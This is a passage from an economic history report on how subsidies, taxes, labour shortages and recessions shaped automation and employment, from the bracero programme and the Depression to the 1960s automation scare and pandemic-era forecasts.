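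Comparing winning and losing applicants for subsidies in Finland gives stronger evidence than comparing firms that chose to buy robots with firms that did not, because the losing applicants wanted the machines too. But Finland is a small country that sells much of its output abroad, so some of the customers for its new products may have switched from foreign firms. Firms that seek public money for technology may also be unusually keen to develop new products, in which case a subsidy open to everyone would produce fewer jobs.

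Italy offered a far larger subsidy. From 2017, a firm that bought certain digital machines and connected them to its computer network could deduct 250% of the price from its taxable profits, a policy known as hyper-depreciation. A €1 million machine brought €2.5 million in deductions. At Italy's 24% corporate tax rate, the extra €1.5 million saved €360,000 in tax over several years, before discounting. The American bonus only moves deductions forward, so it is worth a small fraction of that on a similar purchase. Italy replaced the scheme with tax credits in 2020.

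The scheme began when the Italian economy was already growing, so it does not show what such a subsidy would do in a slump. Bisio and colleagues' study of Italian importers of automation equipment covers the scheme's first three years but does not separate machines that firms bought because of the tax break from those they would have bought anyway.

### Does the tax system favour machines too much?

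Even if subsidised machines add jobs, a different tax system might add more. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimate that American taxes take 25.5% to 33.5% of the return to labour. They estimate that the share taken from the return to equipment and software fell from about 20% in 2000 to about 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax law. More generous depreciation rules account for about half of the decline.

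Suppose a worker costs a firm $100 a day, of which $30 is tax, and a machine that does the same task costs $90, of which $5 is tax. The firm buys the machine and saves $10 a day. Without the taxes, the worker would cost $70 and the machine $85, and the firm would keep the worker. This is "so-so" automation, which replaces people but saves little, and in this case the saving comes entirely from the lower tax on the machine.

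In the model built by Acemoglu and colleagues, the best policy would tax labour at about 18% and capital at about 27%, which would raise employment by 4% and lead firms to automate about 4% fewer tasks. If the government could not change those taxes, a 10% tax on automation would raise employment by 1.1%. This tax would apply only to machines doing tasks that people are still relatively good at, because a higher tax on all capital would also discourage machines that help workers. The benefit to society would be much smaller than the rise in employment, worth only 0.38% of consumption even under the best policy.

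Zwick (2020), in *Comments on "Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?"*, questions the estimates by Acemoglu and colleagues. The best tax rates depend on how strongly people respond to them, and they assume that the supply of capital responds slightly less than the supply of labour. Economists usually assume that capital responds more, and one study of the first bonus period found a response 9 to 21 times as large as Acemoglu and colleagues assume. A larger response would mean a lower best tax rate on capital and a smaller bias towards machines. Zwick also thinks their estimated tax rates for the 2010s may be too low, because firms that save tax through the bonus in one year pay more tax later.

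The bonus also favours machines less than it seems to. Suppose a machine costs $100 and brings in $110 a year later. With a 21% tax and an immediate deduction, the firm pays $79 after tax and keeps $86.90, which is still a 10% return. A tax that lets firms deduct machines at once, as they already deduct wages, therefore neither encourages nor discourages buying them. For a similar reason, a tax on profits does not change how much firms automate in the model by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas. The tax system favours machines mostly because it taxes labour through payroll and income taxes and lets firms deduct the interest on loans for equipment.

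The factory evidence neither confirms nor refutes the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, which implies only that lower taxes on labour would create more jobs, not that a tax cut for all equipment destroys them. Curtis and colleagues measured the average effect of all the machinery that plants bought, which could include some so-so automation along with machines that need operators. But if so-so automation had dominated, production workers should have lost jobs, and instead they gained the most. The flat productivity figures suggest that plants mostly bought more of the kinds of machinery they already had. The bias in the tax code may well be real, but the evidence does not show that it caused much automation in these factories.

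Zwick also doubts that a tax on automation would work in practice. Consultants already help firms relabel parts of buildings as equipment to claim the bonus, and a tax authority would have to decide which machines replace people.

In August 2017 South Korea's government announced that it would cut its tax credit for investment in equipment that raises productivity, then worth 3% to 7% of the price, by up to two percentage points. Newspapers called this the world's first robot tax, though it only made a subsidy smaller. On a machine costing $1 million, the firm lost at most $20,000, about as much as the 50% bonus was worth to an American firm buying computers. By the International Federation of Robotics' count, South Korean robot installations fell from about 39,700 in 2017 to about 37,800 in 2018, and they have stayed near 31,000 a year since 2019. The cut may not have caused this fall, because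 car and electronics makers, who buy most robots, change their spending for many other reasons.

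## Automation when workers are scarce

A shortage of workers can encourage firms to automate by making people harder or more expensive to hire, just as a subsidy does by making machines cheaper. Shortages are rare in a slump, when many people apply for each job. They usually occur late in a recovery, or when workers retire faster than young people and migrants replace them.

A machine that fills a vacant post displaces nobody at the time. Suppose a factory has advertised three welding jobs for a year without success, and buys a robot to do the work. The factory can now fill its orders, but the three posts are gone, so welders who lose their jobs elsewhere in the next recession cannot apply for them in the recovery. The factory's other welders may also get smaller pay rises, because an employer that can automate vacant posts has more bargaining power, as in Leduc and Liu's model. Robots bought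 in a boom could therefore slow hiring after the next recession.

Firms that struggle to hire usually have full order books too. To separate the effect of scarce workers from that of strong demand, economists have studied events that took workers away from some places but not others, for reasons that had little to do with local sales.

### The end of the bracero programme

From 1942 to 1964, agreements between the United States and Mexico let American farms hire Mexican labourers, known as braceros, on contracts that typically lasted six weeks to six months. At its height the programme supplied almost half a million workers a year. President Kennedy argued that it held down the pay of American farm workers, and in 1962 the government greatly raised the wage farms had to offer braceros. President Johnson's administration ended the programme on 31 December 1964.

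Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, tested whether American workers gained from the end of the bracero programme. They used government archives to find the number of braceros in each state and grouped the states by the braceros' share of seasonal farm workers in 1955. The share was above 20% in Arkansas, Arizona, California, New Mexico, South Dakota and Texas, and smaller or zero in the other states. If the programme had been holding down pay, farm wages should have risen fastest after 1964 in those six states, which lost the most workers.

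Wages in those six states rose at about the same rate as in states with few braceros, and more slowly than in states with none. Seasonal jobs for American farm workers did not increase there relative to the other states either. In 1966 the Secretary of Labor claimed that the policy had created tens of thousands of jobs for Americans, based on a rise in three states. Clemens and colleagues found a similar rise in states that had never had braceros.

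One study calculated that, in a state where braceros were 30% of the workforce, losing them should have raised wages by about 12% if farms had changed nothing, and by about 3% if farms had only bought more of the equipment they already used. The data rule out both increases. The study's explanation is that growers switched to a different way of farming.

Suppose a district has 100 fields and 800 workers. Picking a field takes ten workers by hand and five by machine, and growers pick 60 fields by hand and 40 by machine. Then 200 workers leave. If growers switch 40 more fields to machines, the remaining 600 workers are exactly enough to pick 20 fields by hand and 80 by machine. Each method still uses as many workers per field as before, so an extra worker is worth no more to a grower and the wage stays the same.

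Tomatoes fit this account well. Harvesting machines that roughly doubled each worker's output had been available since the late 1950s, but few growers used them until the programme ended, when California's growers adopted them rapidly. Growers in Ohio, which the change did not affect, made no such shift. California may have been about to mechanise anyway, however, and Ohio is an imperfect comparison because its farms and climate are different. The evidence for cotton and sugar beet is only suggestive.

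Growers of asparagus, strawberries, lettuce and several other crops had no comparable machine to buy. Clemens and colleagues studied six such crops and, for five of them, found large and lasting relative declines in output in the states that had relied on braceros. Tomato and cotton output fell only modestly and soon recovered.

Clemens and colleagues found little sign that unauthorised Mexican workers took the braceros' places. Over 99.5% of the braceros who arrived in 1963 and 1964 registered as returning to Mexico, and border arrests did not rise much in the years immediately afterwards. Farm lobbyists also do not seem to have stopped defending the programme once they had machines, since support in Congress fell only among representatives of states that did not use braceros.

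### The Mississippi flood of 1927

In 1927 the Mississippi broke through its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles. Many of the black labourers and sharecroppers who worked the cotton plantations ended up in Red Cross camps, which local white planters effectively controlled. Guards forced people to work and beat some who tried to leave. Planters could apply to the Red Cross to have "their" workers sent back. Many families went to Chicago and other northern cities instead.

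In *When the Levee Breaks*, Hornbeck and Naidu (2013) compared flooded counties with unflooded ones in the same state that had been similar before the flood, 163 counties in all. By 1930 the black share of the population had fallen by 14% in flooded counties relative to the others. (In a county that was half black, a fall of this size would take the share to 43%.) Enough white people moved in to keep the total population roughly the same. But planters had lost the workers they could most easily underpay, and Hornbeck and Naidu infer that labour became more expensive. There are no county wage figures to test this.

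Farms in the flooded counties mechanized slowly. In 1930 the value of farm equipment was about the same in flooded and unflooded counties. By 1940 it was between 46% and 81% higher in the flooded ones, depending on which differences between counties Hornbeck and Naidu controlled for. Even then the flooded counties had only about one extra tractor for every 25 farms. California's tomato growers could switch to machines in a season or two because the harvester was already on sale, but cotton growers had no widely available mechanical picker until much later.

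Scarcity may not have been the only cause of mechanisation. Planters needed so many hands at harvest that they kept tenants on yearly contracts, so they had little reason to mechanise ploughing. Hornbeck and Naidu suggest that the Depression made it easier to hire pickers for wages, which may have helped planters buy machines for the rest of the year's work. If so, plentiful workers encouraged some mechanisation. Their comparison holds when they allow for New Deal spending, and counties near other large southern rivers that did not flood showed no similar change.

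Mechanisation did not make the planters noticeably richer at first. Land values in the flooded counties did not rise sharply, and the planters had fought to keep the old system. But by 1940 the value of crops per resident was about 45% higher in the flooded counties than in the unflooded ones, after the two had moved together from 1910 to 1930.

### Immigration quotas in the 1920s

In the early 1910s about 800,000 people a year entered the United States. A 1921 law limited arrivals from Europe to 360,000, and by 1929 the limit was 150,000. The quotas favoured northern and western Europe, and the southern and eastern European share of immigration fell from 70% in the 1910s to 15% after 1924.

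Abramitzky, Ager and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Immigration Restrictions on Local Labor Markets*, used this difference to compare 460 local areas. If two towns had the same share of immigrants in 1900, but one town's were Italian and the other's German, the quotas cut off far more new arrivals to the town with Italian immigrants. A one-point increase in exposure to the quotas meant about 1.5 fewer recent immigrants per 100 residents in urban areas and 0.7 fewer in rural ones.

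Predicted earnings, based on each man's occupation, age and state, did not rise for American-born workers in the exposed areas. This measure would miss a raise for a man who stayed in the same job. Census data on factories suggest that wages rose by about 1% for each one-percentage-point fall in the foreign-born share, but this estimate is only marginally significant and also includes immigrants' pay.

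How employers replaced the missing workers depended on what was available. Urban areas attracted Americans from elsewhere, along with Canadians and Mexicans, whom the quotas did not cover. About 2.6 other workers arrived for every 1.5 immigrants lost, although the ratio was closer to one for one in manufacturing. Factories did not add horsepower per worker. Farmers shifted land from hay and corn to wheat, which needs more machinery and fewer workers, and spent less on labour. Mines had neither option, because miners still did most drilling, blasting and loading by hand, and machines for this work spread only in the 1940s. The mining industry shrank, and capital per miner fell.

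A shortage of workers leads to automation only if employers have a suitable machine and cannot easily find other workers. Urban factories in the 1920s could find other workers, so they did not change their methods when one group became scarce.

### Ageing countries buy more robots

Ageing shrinks the workforce more gradually, and firms can see it coming. In *Demographics and Automation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021) argue that ageing encourages firms to adopt robots because younger and middle-aged people do most manual production work. When there are fewer of them for each older worker, their labour becomes more expensive, so a robot saves more money.

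"Demographics and Automation", by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, compares ageing across countries with the growth in robots per thousand workers from 1993 to 2014. It measures ageing as the rise in the ratio of workers over 56 to those aged 21 to 55. Ageing alone explains about 35% of the variation between countries in robot adoption. A rise of 10 percentage points in the ratio, for example from 30 older workers per 100 younger ones to 40, was associated with 1.6 more robots per thousand workers, compared with an average increase of 3. If the United States had aged as Germany did, the gap in robot adoption between them would be half as large.

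Successful factories might attract young immigrants, so robots and the age of the workforce could affect each other. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore predicted ageing from birth rates in earlier decades, which today's factories cannot have influenced, and found a very similar result. Current and expected future ageing predicted robot adoption, but past ageing did not. Ageing countries also imported more of other labour-saving equipment, such as automatic welding machines, but not more computers or manual machine tools. This is consistent with firms replacing manual workers rather than modernising in general.

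The main reason to doubt the link between ageing and robot use is that Germany, Japan and South Korea also have large car and electronics industries, which buy most robots. But Acemoglu and Restrepo found the same pattern within the United States, where firms that install robots cluster in commuting zones that are ageing faster, so the history of three countries cannot account for all of it. Even so, nearly two-thirds of the variation between countries has other causes. Robot sales in ageing countries also swing from year to year, as when Japan's fell in 2025.

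Automation adopted when workers are scarce can offset some of the output a country loses as its workers retire. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that ageing raised output per worker in the industries that were easiest to automate, but lowered workers' share of income there.

### Robots in Japanese nursing homes

Japan expects to be short of 570,000 care workers by 2040, and since 2015 its government has funded subsidies for nursing homes that buy robots. Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (*Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, 2026) studied 857 homes in 2017, when 26% had at least one robot. The most common kind monitors whether residents have left their beds or fallen, and others help staff lift people.

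Homes with robots had 3% to 8% more staff than similar homes without. Because well-run homes may both hire more and buy more robots, Eggleston and colleagues used the number of robots each prefecture planned to subsidise as an instrument. The estimates then rose to 28% more care workers and 39% more nurses. All the increase came from non-regular staff, who have flexible contracts and often work part-time. About a third of all homes had a problem keeping staff, and managers at homes with robots were less likely to report one. Staff turnover was also lower at these homes, but the difference was not statistically significant, and pay was similar.

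The staffing estimates are too large to take literally. The average home had 42 care workers, so a 28% increase is about 12 more people, while the subsidy was typically half the price of a robot, up to about $1,000. Homes with robots did not have faster revenue growth that could have paid for the extra staff. The most likely explanation, which Eggleston and colleagues raise, is that homes replaced some full-time posts with several part-time ones. Their data do not include hours, so total hours worked may not have risen. The subsidies also came from a larger fund that prefectures used for other improvements to care. Eggleston and colleagues allowed for whether a prefecture also subsidised recruitment or buildings, but apparently not for how much it spent.

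The finding about retention is easier to believe, because lifting residents injures care workers' backs and they cite back pain as a reason for leaving. *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, a later study by Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston of homes between 2020 and 2022, also found higher employment, higher retention and fewer pressure ulcers in homes that adopted robots. It did not use an instrumental variable, so better management in those homes could explain some of the difference. Robots that help residents move about were associated with more falls.

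### A shortage or low pay?

Employers who cannot fill a job at the wage they offer usually call it a shortage, but some could fill it by paying more. Suppose a factory employs seven welders at $20 an hour and wants ten. To attract three more it must offer $24, and the other seven will expect the same. Hiring them would raise its wage bill by $100 an hour, from $140 to $240. If a robot can do the work of three welders for $80 an hour, the factory will buy the robot, even though three people would do the work for $72.

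The manager is right that nobody suitable applies at $20. But without the robot, the seven welders would have received a rise of $4 an hour, and three others would have taken jobs at $24. If no more welders were available at any realistic wage, the robot would deprive nobody of a job and the factory could still make more. The two cases look the same in a survey that asks managers whether they struggle to hire. Data on pay help to tell them apart, since employers who badly need workers normally offer more before they give up.

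Japanese care work looks more like the first case. It had about twice as many job offers per applicant as the economy as a whole, yet the average care worker earned 965 yen an hour in 2017, only 7% more than the average minimum wage. Nursing homes have limited ability to raise wages because the government fixes the prices they charge. That policy partly causes the shortage, and subsidised robots are one way to ease it without raising prices.

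The claim that American manufacturers buy robots because they cannot hire should be checked against factory vacancies and pay. The International Federation of Robotics cites vacant truck-driving jobs, which have little to do with factory robots. The flat hours in American business in the third quarter of 2026 are consistent with a lack of workers, but also with firms not wanting to hire. A shortage in manufacturing would mean many unfilled factory jobs and factory pay rising faster than pay elsewhere. If vacancies and factory employment were falling together, weak demand for workers would be the better explanation. Benmelech and Zator found more automation at German firms that had trouble recruiting, so the claim is plausible for some firms, but their finding does not show that shortages caused the rise in American robot purchases in 2025.

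### Scarce workers, scarce orders

Automation can support output when firms are short of workers. Tomato growers, who had a machine available, kept up production far better than growers of most crops that had none, and mining areas that lost immigrants produced less. But mechanisation also deprived American farm workers of the wage rise that the loss of the braceros should have brought them.

In a slump, firms lack orders. If the factory in the example has enough work for only five of its seven welders, a robot that does the work of three does not help the factory sell more at its current prices, and the factory needs two welders instead of five. The good results from places short of workers therefore do not apply to robots that firms buy during a recession.

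The same studies also give a reason to expect fewer such purchases when workers are plentiful. Acemoglu and Restrepo cite work by Ethan Lewis, who found that factories automated more in American cities that received fewer low-skilled immigrants, and by Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri, whose model implies that stagnant wages delayed the spread of tractors before 1940. Labour may not become much cheaper in a recession, but it becomes easier to find. California's growers left the tomato harvester largely unused for years while they could hire braceros. A firm with many applicants has a similar reason to wait, and is more likely to order robots late in the recovery, when applicants are scarce.

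## The Great Depression and the automation debate of 1958-1966

Americans blamed machines for lost jobs in the 1930s and again after the recessions of 1958 and 1961, long before the jobless recoveries that began in 1991. Both episodes ended in a boom, so it is possible to see whether the jobs came back when demand recovered.

Unemployment rose from 3.2% in 1929 to about 25% in 1933. Estimates of how far it then fell differ because the economist Stanley Lebergott counted people on work relief, the temporary jobs that the government created for the unemployed, as unemployed, while Michael Darby counted them as employed. Field (2003), in *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century*, gives both sets of figures. The 1937 rate was 14.3% by Lebergott's count and 9.2% by Darby's. The 1941 rates were 9.9% and 6%, both still well above the 1929 level. Darby's figures are a better measure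 of how many people had no work at all, and Lebergott's of how many could not find an ordinary job.

### Fast productivity growth in a depression

The economic historian Alexander Field argues that American technology advanced faster between 1929 and 1941 than in any comparable period. His argument depends on comparing years at similar points in the business cycle. John Kendrick, whose data Field uses, had ended the comparison in 1937 and found that TFP grew by 1.6% a year after 1929, compared with 2% in the 1920s. Field chose 1941 because unemployment was closer to its 1929 level by then and the United States had not yet spent much on the war. The table shows yearly percentage growth in the private economy outside farming.

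| | 1919–1929 | 1929–1941 | 1941–1948 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 2.27 | 2.35 | 1.71 |
| TFP | 2.02 | 2.31 | 1.29 |
| TFP, railways | 1.63 | 2.91 | 2.56 |
| TFP, electric utilities | 2.51 | 5.55 | 5.87 |
| TFP, telephones | 1.60 | 2.01 | 0.53 |

Nearly all the growth in output per hour between 1929 and 1941 came from total factor productivity (TFP). Investment was very low and capital per hour worked fell, so the 1930s are weak support for the idea that heavy spending on machines during a slump pays off in the recovery.

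*The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle* (Field, 2026) attributes the growth to three main sources. Factories finished switching from overhead shafts and belts, which had carried steam power, to small electric motors, and could then rearrange their work on a single floor. Firms increased the number of researchers they employed from 10,918 in 1933 to 27,777 in 1940. Governments built highways, bridges, airports and dams, which helped transport and distribution most. Of the three, only the switch to electric motors is close to automation, and Field dates most of that change to the 1920s. The railways improved mainly by reorganising, without much new equipment.

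The case for 1941 as the end point is reasonable, but the result depends heavily on it. Kendrick's rate to 1937 and Field's rate to 1941 imply that TFP grew by about 3.6% a year from 1937 to 1941, so more than half of the twelve-year gain came in those four years. Some of that was probably the usual rise in productivity when firms put idle staff and machines back to work. Field could answer that 1941 was still a worse year than 1929, so the comparison should, if anything, understate the progress. The economist Robert Gordon later adjusted the figures for firms using old buildings and equipment for longer during the Depression, and found slightly faster growth from 1950 to 1964 than from 1928 to 1950. Field objects that equipment used past its normal life does less work.

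Even if Field is right about the speed of progress, the Depression may not have caused it. Field writes that progress in chemicals, aviation and electrical machinery was largely independent of the slump, and attributes the timing partly to luck. The railways are the main exception, because a shortage of money forced them to get more out of what they had. Their response fits the opportunity-cost view, since they reorganised at little cost.

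Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti (2023), in *Financial Disruptions and the Organization of Innovation*, used a century of American patents to compare areas that the crisis hit harder with areas it hit less. Patenting by independent inventors fell sharply in the harder-hit areas and stayed low, mostly because the inventors had lost access to finance. The fall was larger among young and inexperienced inventors and for lower-quality patents. Innovation by large firms increased. An earlier version, *Crisis Innovation*, found no change in how often later patents cited work from these areas, which suggests that most of the lost inventions were not very influential.

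Nanda and Nicholas, in *Did Bank Distress Stifle Innovation During the Great Depression?*, found that large firms also innovated less when they were near troubled banks, especially in industries that need a lot of capital. The damage to the national total was limited because many research-intensive firms were in places with sounder banks or in industries that needed less capital. Patents measure invention rather than purchases of machines, but the pattern fits the credit part of the demand-and-uncertainty view.

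### Car plants and concrete works

The number of American car plants fell by 42% between 1929 and 1933. Caballero and Hammour cite these closures as an example of "cleansing". But in *Intra-Industry Heterogeneity and the Great Depression*, Bresnahan and Raff (1991) followed individual plants from 1929 to 1935 and found, to their surprise, that output did not shift towards the lower-cost plants among the survivors. It should have shifted that way if the slump had generally favoured efficient plants.

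Field doubts that such closures explain much of the productivity growth up to 1941, because much of the gain from closing the weakest plants would have disappeared as demand returned. The car industry was also unusual. More than half of radio factories closed, but economies of scale played no large role in which ones survived, according to *The Determinants of Plant Survival in the U.S. Radio Equipment Industry* (2015).

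A study of concrete makers bears more directly on automation because it measures the machinery each plant used. In *The Labor Market Consequences of Technology Adoption*, Morin matched 630 plants that appeared in both the 1929 and 1935 censuses of manufacturers. They averaged 13 workers. Concrete is heavy and hardens within hours, so makers have to be near their customers and cannot move to wherever electricity is cheap.

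Morin used each state's reliance on coal for its electricity in 1927 as an instrument. Hydroelectric stations already captured about 90% of the energy in falling water, so they had little room to improve. Coal-fired stations captured about 25% of the energy in coal and were becoming more efficient, so the price of electricity fell faster in states that burned coal.

Where electricity became cheaper, concrete plants installed more electric horsepower per worker and employed fewer people, but they did not produce significantly more concrete. Cheaper electricity accounts for about 15% of the fall in employment. In a 2016 summary, Morin explains that plants did cut their prices, but customers bought too little extra concrete to make up for the labour saved. This matches the low price elasticity case in the earlier furniture example.

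Morin reports larger effects on employment, productivity and workers' share of income in counties where the Depression was deeper, and takes this as support for the opportunity-cost view, that firms use a slump to modernise. That view also predicts that plants in these counties installed more machinery, which Morin does not name among the larger effects. A simpler reading is that these plants, like the welding factory with too few orders, could use the machines only to cut jobs.

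Concrete output did not fall more in coal-burning states than elsewhere, which is evidence against the explanation that these states had more industry and so a worse Depression. The estimate still rests on differences between only 42 states, and it leaves about 85% of the job losses to other causes. It also does not count any jobs that cheaper concrete may have created among builders.

### The telephone operators

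The best-documented case of automation in this period is the replacement of telephone operators. In 1920, operating a switchboard was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T, which ran most of the telephone network, installed mechanical switches that let callers dial numbers themselves in exchanges serving over half of the country.

*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compared 261 smaller cities that had changed to dial telephones by 1940 with about 2,600 that had not. The timing depended mainly on city size, because manual switchboards became slow and expensive as the number of possible connections grew. But similar towns sometimes changed years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial telephones in 1924, and Lowell, ten miles away, got them in 1939.

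After a city switched to dial telephones, the number of young women working as operators fell by 50% to 80% almost at once. Feigenbaum and Gross followed the existing operators from one census to the next, using family trees to trace women who had changed their names when they married. Ten years later, operators from cities that had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators than those from other cities. Those over 25 at the start were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Operators who still worked were in occupations that paid about 5% less. Similarly, Haustein (2025) found that the spread of electric refrigerators made workers in the ice trade about 11 percentage points more likely to leave it.

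Women who reached working age after the change did much better. Among young women with jobs, the share who were operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in secretarial work rose by 0.5 points and the share in restaurants by 0.8. The estimated change in their overall employment rate was close to zero, at +0.03 points. A loss as large as the number of operator jobs lost is unlikely, but the margin of error does not rule it out. Many of the younger women also took lower-paid work, such as waitressing.

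Much of the new secretarial work was in local industries that had not employed secretaries before, such as, perhaps, a doctor's office hiring its first stenographer. Feigenbaum and Gross interpret this as the new-task effect, and they also suspect that some of these employers had already wanted such staff but could not get them while the telephone company was hiring. The replacement jobs did not come from cheaper calls, since telephone companies often raised their charges when they introduced dialling.

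That adjustment depended on employers wanting to hire. In the cities hit hardest in the first years of the Depression, employment of young women did fall after the change to dial telephones, and it fell more where the slump had been deeper. Farm workers displaced by tractors in the 1930s also struggled to find other work, and many ended up on subsistence farms. This supports the pessimists in one respect, because workers displaced by machines in a slump have fewer other jobs to move to.

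### How much unemployment weak demand explains

Morin notes that a 1936 report in the House of Representatives called labour-saving devices "the chief cause of the growing number of unemployed". This was easy to believe because output could grow without adding hours of work. Output per hour rose by 2.35% a year, or 32% between 1929 and 1941, so output had to grow by 32% just to keep total hours worked level. It grew by roughly that much, and Field finds that the private sector used hardly more labour and capital in 1941 than in 1929. The population had grown in the meantime, so employment lagged even as productivity rose.

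But productivity had grown almost as fast in the 1920s, by 2.27% a year, and that decade ended with 3.2% unemployment. The difference, 0.08 points a year, adds up to about 1% over twelve years. (In a 2026 essay, Field puts growth after 1929 at almost 3%, which would make the difference about 9% if the figure for the 1920s stayed the same.) Sales changed far more. Real output fell by about a quarter between 1929 and 1933. If output had stayed level, four years of productivity growth at 2.35% would have reduced the hours firms needed by 9%. The fall in output would have reduced them by about 25% even with no productivity growth.

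Events later in the decade also point to weak demand as the main cause of unemployment. Unemployment, with relief workers counted as unemployed, jumped from 14.3% in 1937 to about 19% in 1938, after the government cut spending and credit tightened. Technology does not change enough in a year to explain that jump. When war spending raised output to the economy's capacity, unemployment almost vanished, although the electric motors and dial telephones were still in use. The war is an imperfect test, because unemployment also fell as the armed forces grew from 1.8 million people in 1941 to 12.1 million in 1945. Still, weak demand explains most of the unemployment of the 1930s, and machines at most made it somewhat worse in particular trades.

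Histories of single trades cannot answer that national question, though they are good at showing how a machine changes the work, how quickly, and who loses by it. Dial switching, for instance, hurt experienced women operators much more than the women who came after them. But comparing cities with and without dial telephones, like other regional comparisons, cannot show how many Americans would have been employed in 1935 if AT&T had installed no dial switches. Researchers also tend to choose trades in which machines eliminated a whole occupation, and most automation does not go that far.

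### The automation scare

The fear returned after two recessions close together. Unemployment averaged 4.3% in 1957 and 6.8% in 1958. It fell only to 5.5% in 1959 and 1960, and the next recession raised it to 6.7% in 1961. Because each recovery seemed to leave more people out of work, many Americans concluded that automatic machinery in factories, mines and offices was permanently eliminating jobs. In February 1962 President Kennedy told reporters that maintaining full employment while automation replaced men was the major domestic challenge of the decade.

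The next month Kennedy signed the Manpower Development and Training Act, which paid for training and gave trainees living allowances. Congress intended it mainly for experienced workers whose skills the new machines had made obsolete. As the economy improved, most of these workers found jobs without help, and the programme shifted to young people and others with little schooling.

Economists disagreed about whether training was the right remedy. Charles Killingsworth of Michigan State University argued that technology had shifted demand from people with little education to people with a lot. He thought a general stimulus would run into shortages of educated workers long before unemployment fell to 4%. Kennedy's Council of Economic Advisers, under Walter Heller, replied that the problem was too little spending. It proposed a large tax cut, which Congress passed in February 1964. A month later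 a group of academics and activists sent President Johnson a memorandum, *The Triple Revolution*, arguing that computers and automatic machines were breaking the link between work and income, and that the government should guarantee everyone an income.

Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress in 1964. Its 14 members included the union leader Walter Reuther, Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM, and the economist Robert Solow. Its 1966 report, *Technology and the American Economy*, concluded that technology "eliminates jobs, not work".

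The commission first checked whether productivity growth had accelerated as supposed, and found a modest increase. Output per hour in the private economy had grown by about 2% a year in the decades before the end of the Second World War and by about 3.2% a year since 1947. Much of the acceleration came from farming. Outside farming, growth had risen only from about 2% to 2.5%.

The commission then asked how fast demand must grow to keep unemployment from rising. If output per hour grows by 2.5% a year and the labour force by 1.5%, and working hours do not change, output has to grow by about 4% a year. If it grows by only 3%, unemployment rises by roughly a percentage point a year, whatever kind of machines firms buy. The commission recognised that faster productivity growth raises the required rate, but it held the government responsible for keeping demand growing fast enough, which it could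 do through its budget and interest rates.

This also explains why the unemployed were mostly people with little education. The commission pictured workers standing in a line, with those most attractive to employers at the front. Demand determines how far down the line employers hire, while schooling and technology affect each worker's place in it. If there are 100 people and 93 jobs, training the person in 98th place may move them up to 80th, but seven people will still have no job. After 2007, employers asked for more qualifications when applicants were plentiful, which fits this picture.

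### Who the expansion of the 1960s left behind

The expansion was a fairly good test of the commission's reasoning. Real GDP grew by about 2.8% a year between 1957 and 1961 and by almost 6% a year between 1961 and 1966. Unemployment fell from 6.7% in 1961 to 3.8% in 1966, lower than before the recession of 1958, without a slowdown in productivity growth. Killingsworth had expected shortages to stop the fall above 4%, but they did not, although inflation rose to about 3% in 1966.

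The war in Vietnam helped lower unemployment, as the armed forces grew by more than 400,000 people between mid-1965 and mid-1966. If all of them would otherwise have been unemployed, the unemployment rate in 1966 would have been about 4.4% instead of 3.8%. Military orders also created jobs at home, but those jobs came from higher demand. As with the 1930s, nobody can observe how the expansion would have gone without the tax cut or the war.

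The gains were uneven. Unemployment among Americans officially classified as non-white fell from 12.4% in 1961 to 7.3% in 1966, but was still more than twice the white rate of 3.4%. Teenage unemployment was 12.8% in 1966, up from 11.6% in 1957 even though the national rate had fallen, partly because baby boomers were starting to look for work. The commission did not expect demand alone to help the people employers hired last, and recommended public service jobs for them as well as a minimum income for families.

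Coal mining regions did worst. In 1950 about 416,000 miners dug 516 million tons of bituminous coal, the most common kind. Over the next decade sales fell as railways changed to diesel and households to oil and gas, while mines installed machines that cut and loaded coal in one operation. By 1965 output was back to 512 million tons, but mines employed only about 134,000 miners, about a third as many as in 1950. Many people left West Virginia to look for work elsewhere, and the state's population fell by 7% in the 1950s and by another 6% in the 1960s, during the longest expansion the country had yet had.

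## The pandemic recession and the AI investment boom

In 2020 several teams of economists predicted that the pandemic would push firms to automate and that some of the lost jobs would never return. Enough time has passed to check these predictions. The later boom in AI investment began during an expansion, so economists can use it to test whether heavy spending on new technology raises growth, but not whether such spending ends a slump.

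### What economists predicted in 2020

The pandemic gave firms a new reason to automate, because robots cannot catch a virus. Leduc and Liu (2020), in *Can Pandemic-Induced Job Uncertainty Stimulate Automation?*, added this reason to a model of the business cycle. If outbreaks keep returning, a firm cannot know how much its workers will be able to produce, so machines become the safer choice. But the same uncertainty makes people spend less, which lowers the value of new machines. In the model, uncertainty about workers increased automation if nothing else changed, and the extra automation reduced the fall in demand.

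Chernoff and Warman (2020), in *COVID-19 and Implications for Automation*, looked for occupations that machines could take over and that carried a high risk of infection. American women with low to middling pay and education were the most likely to hold such jobs, and data for 25 other countries showed the same pattern. Şahin (2021), in *Discussion of COVID-19 and Implications for Automation*, summarised their premise as the idea that a shock can speed up an existing trend.

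In *“Forced Automation” by COVID-19?*, Ding and Saenz Molina (2020) of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia expected most pandemic job losses to be temporary. But when they repeated their analysis for the Great Recession, the results suggested that losses of automatable jobs could become permanent during the recovery. They thought minority workers were at particular risk.

In *Pandemics and Automation*, written for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Saadi Sedik and Yoo (2021) studied robot adoption after SARS in 2003, swine flu in 2009, MERS in 2012 and Ebola in 2014. They used data on robot installations per 1,000 employees in 18 industries and 40 countries between 2000 and 2018. Robot adoption sped up after an epidemic, especially a severe one that came with a deep downturn. In their summary for the IMF's blog, *What Pandemics Mean for Robots and Inequality*, they warned of a jobless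 recovery for low-skilled workers.

Those four epidemics are a poor basis for a forecast. Swine flu arrived during the Great Recession, so postponed robot orders that firms were catching up on could be mistaken for a response to the virus. Almost all Ebola deaths were in three West African countries that had hardly any robots.

### The jobs came back

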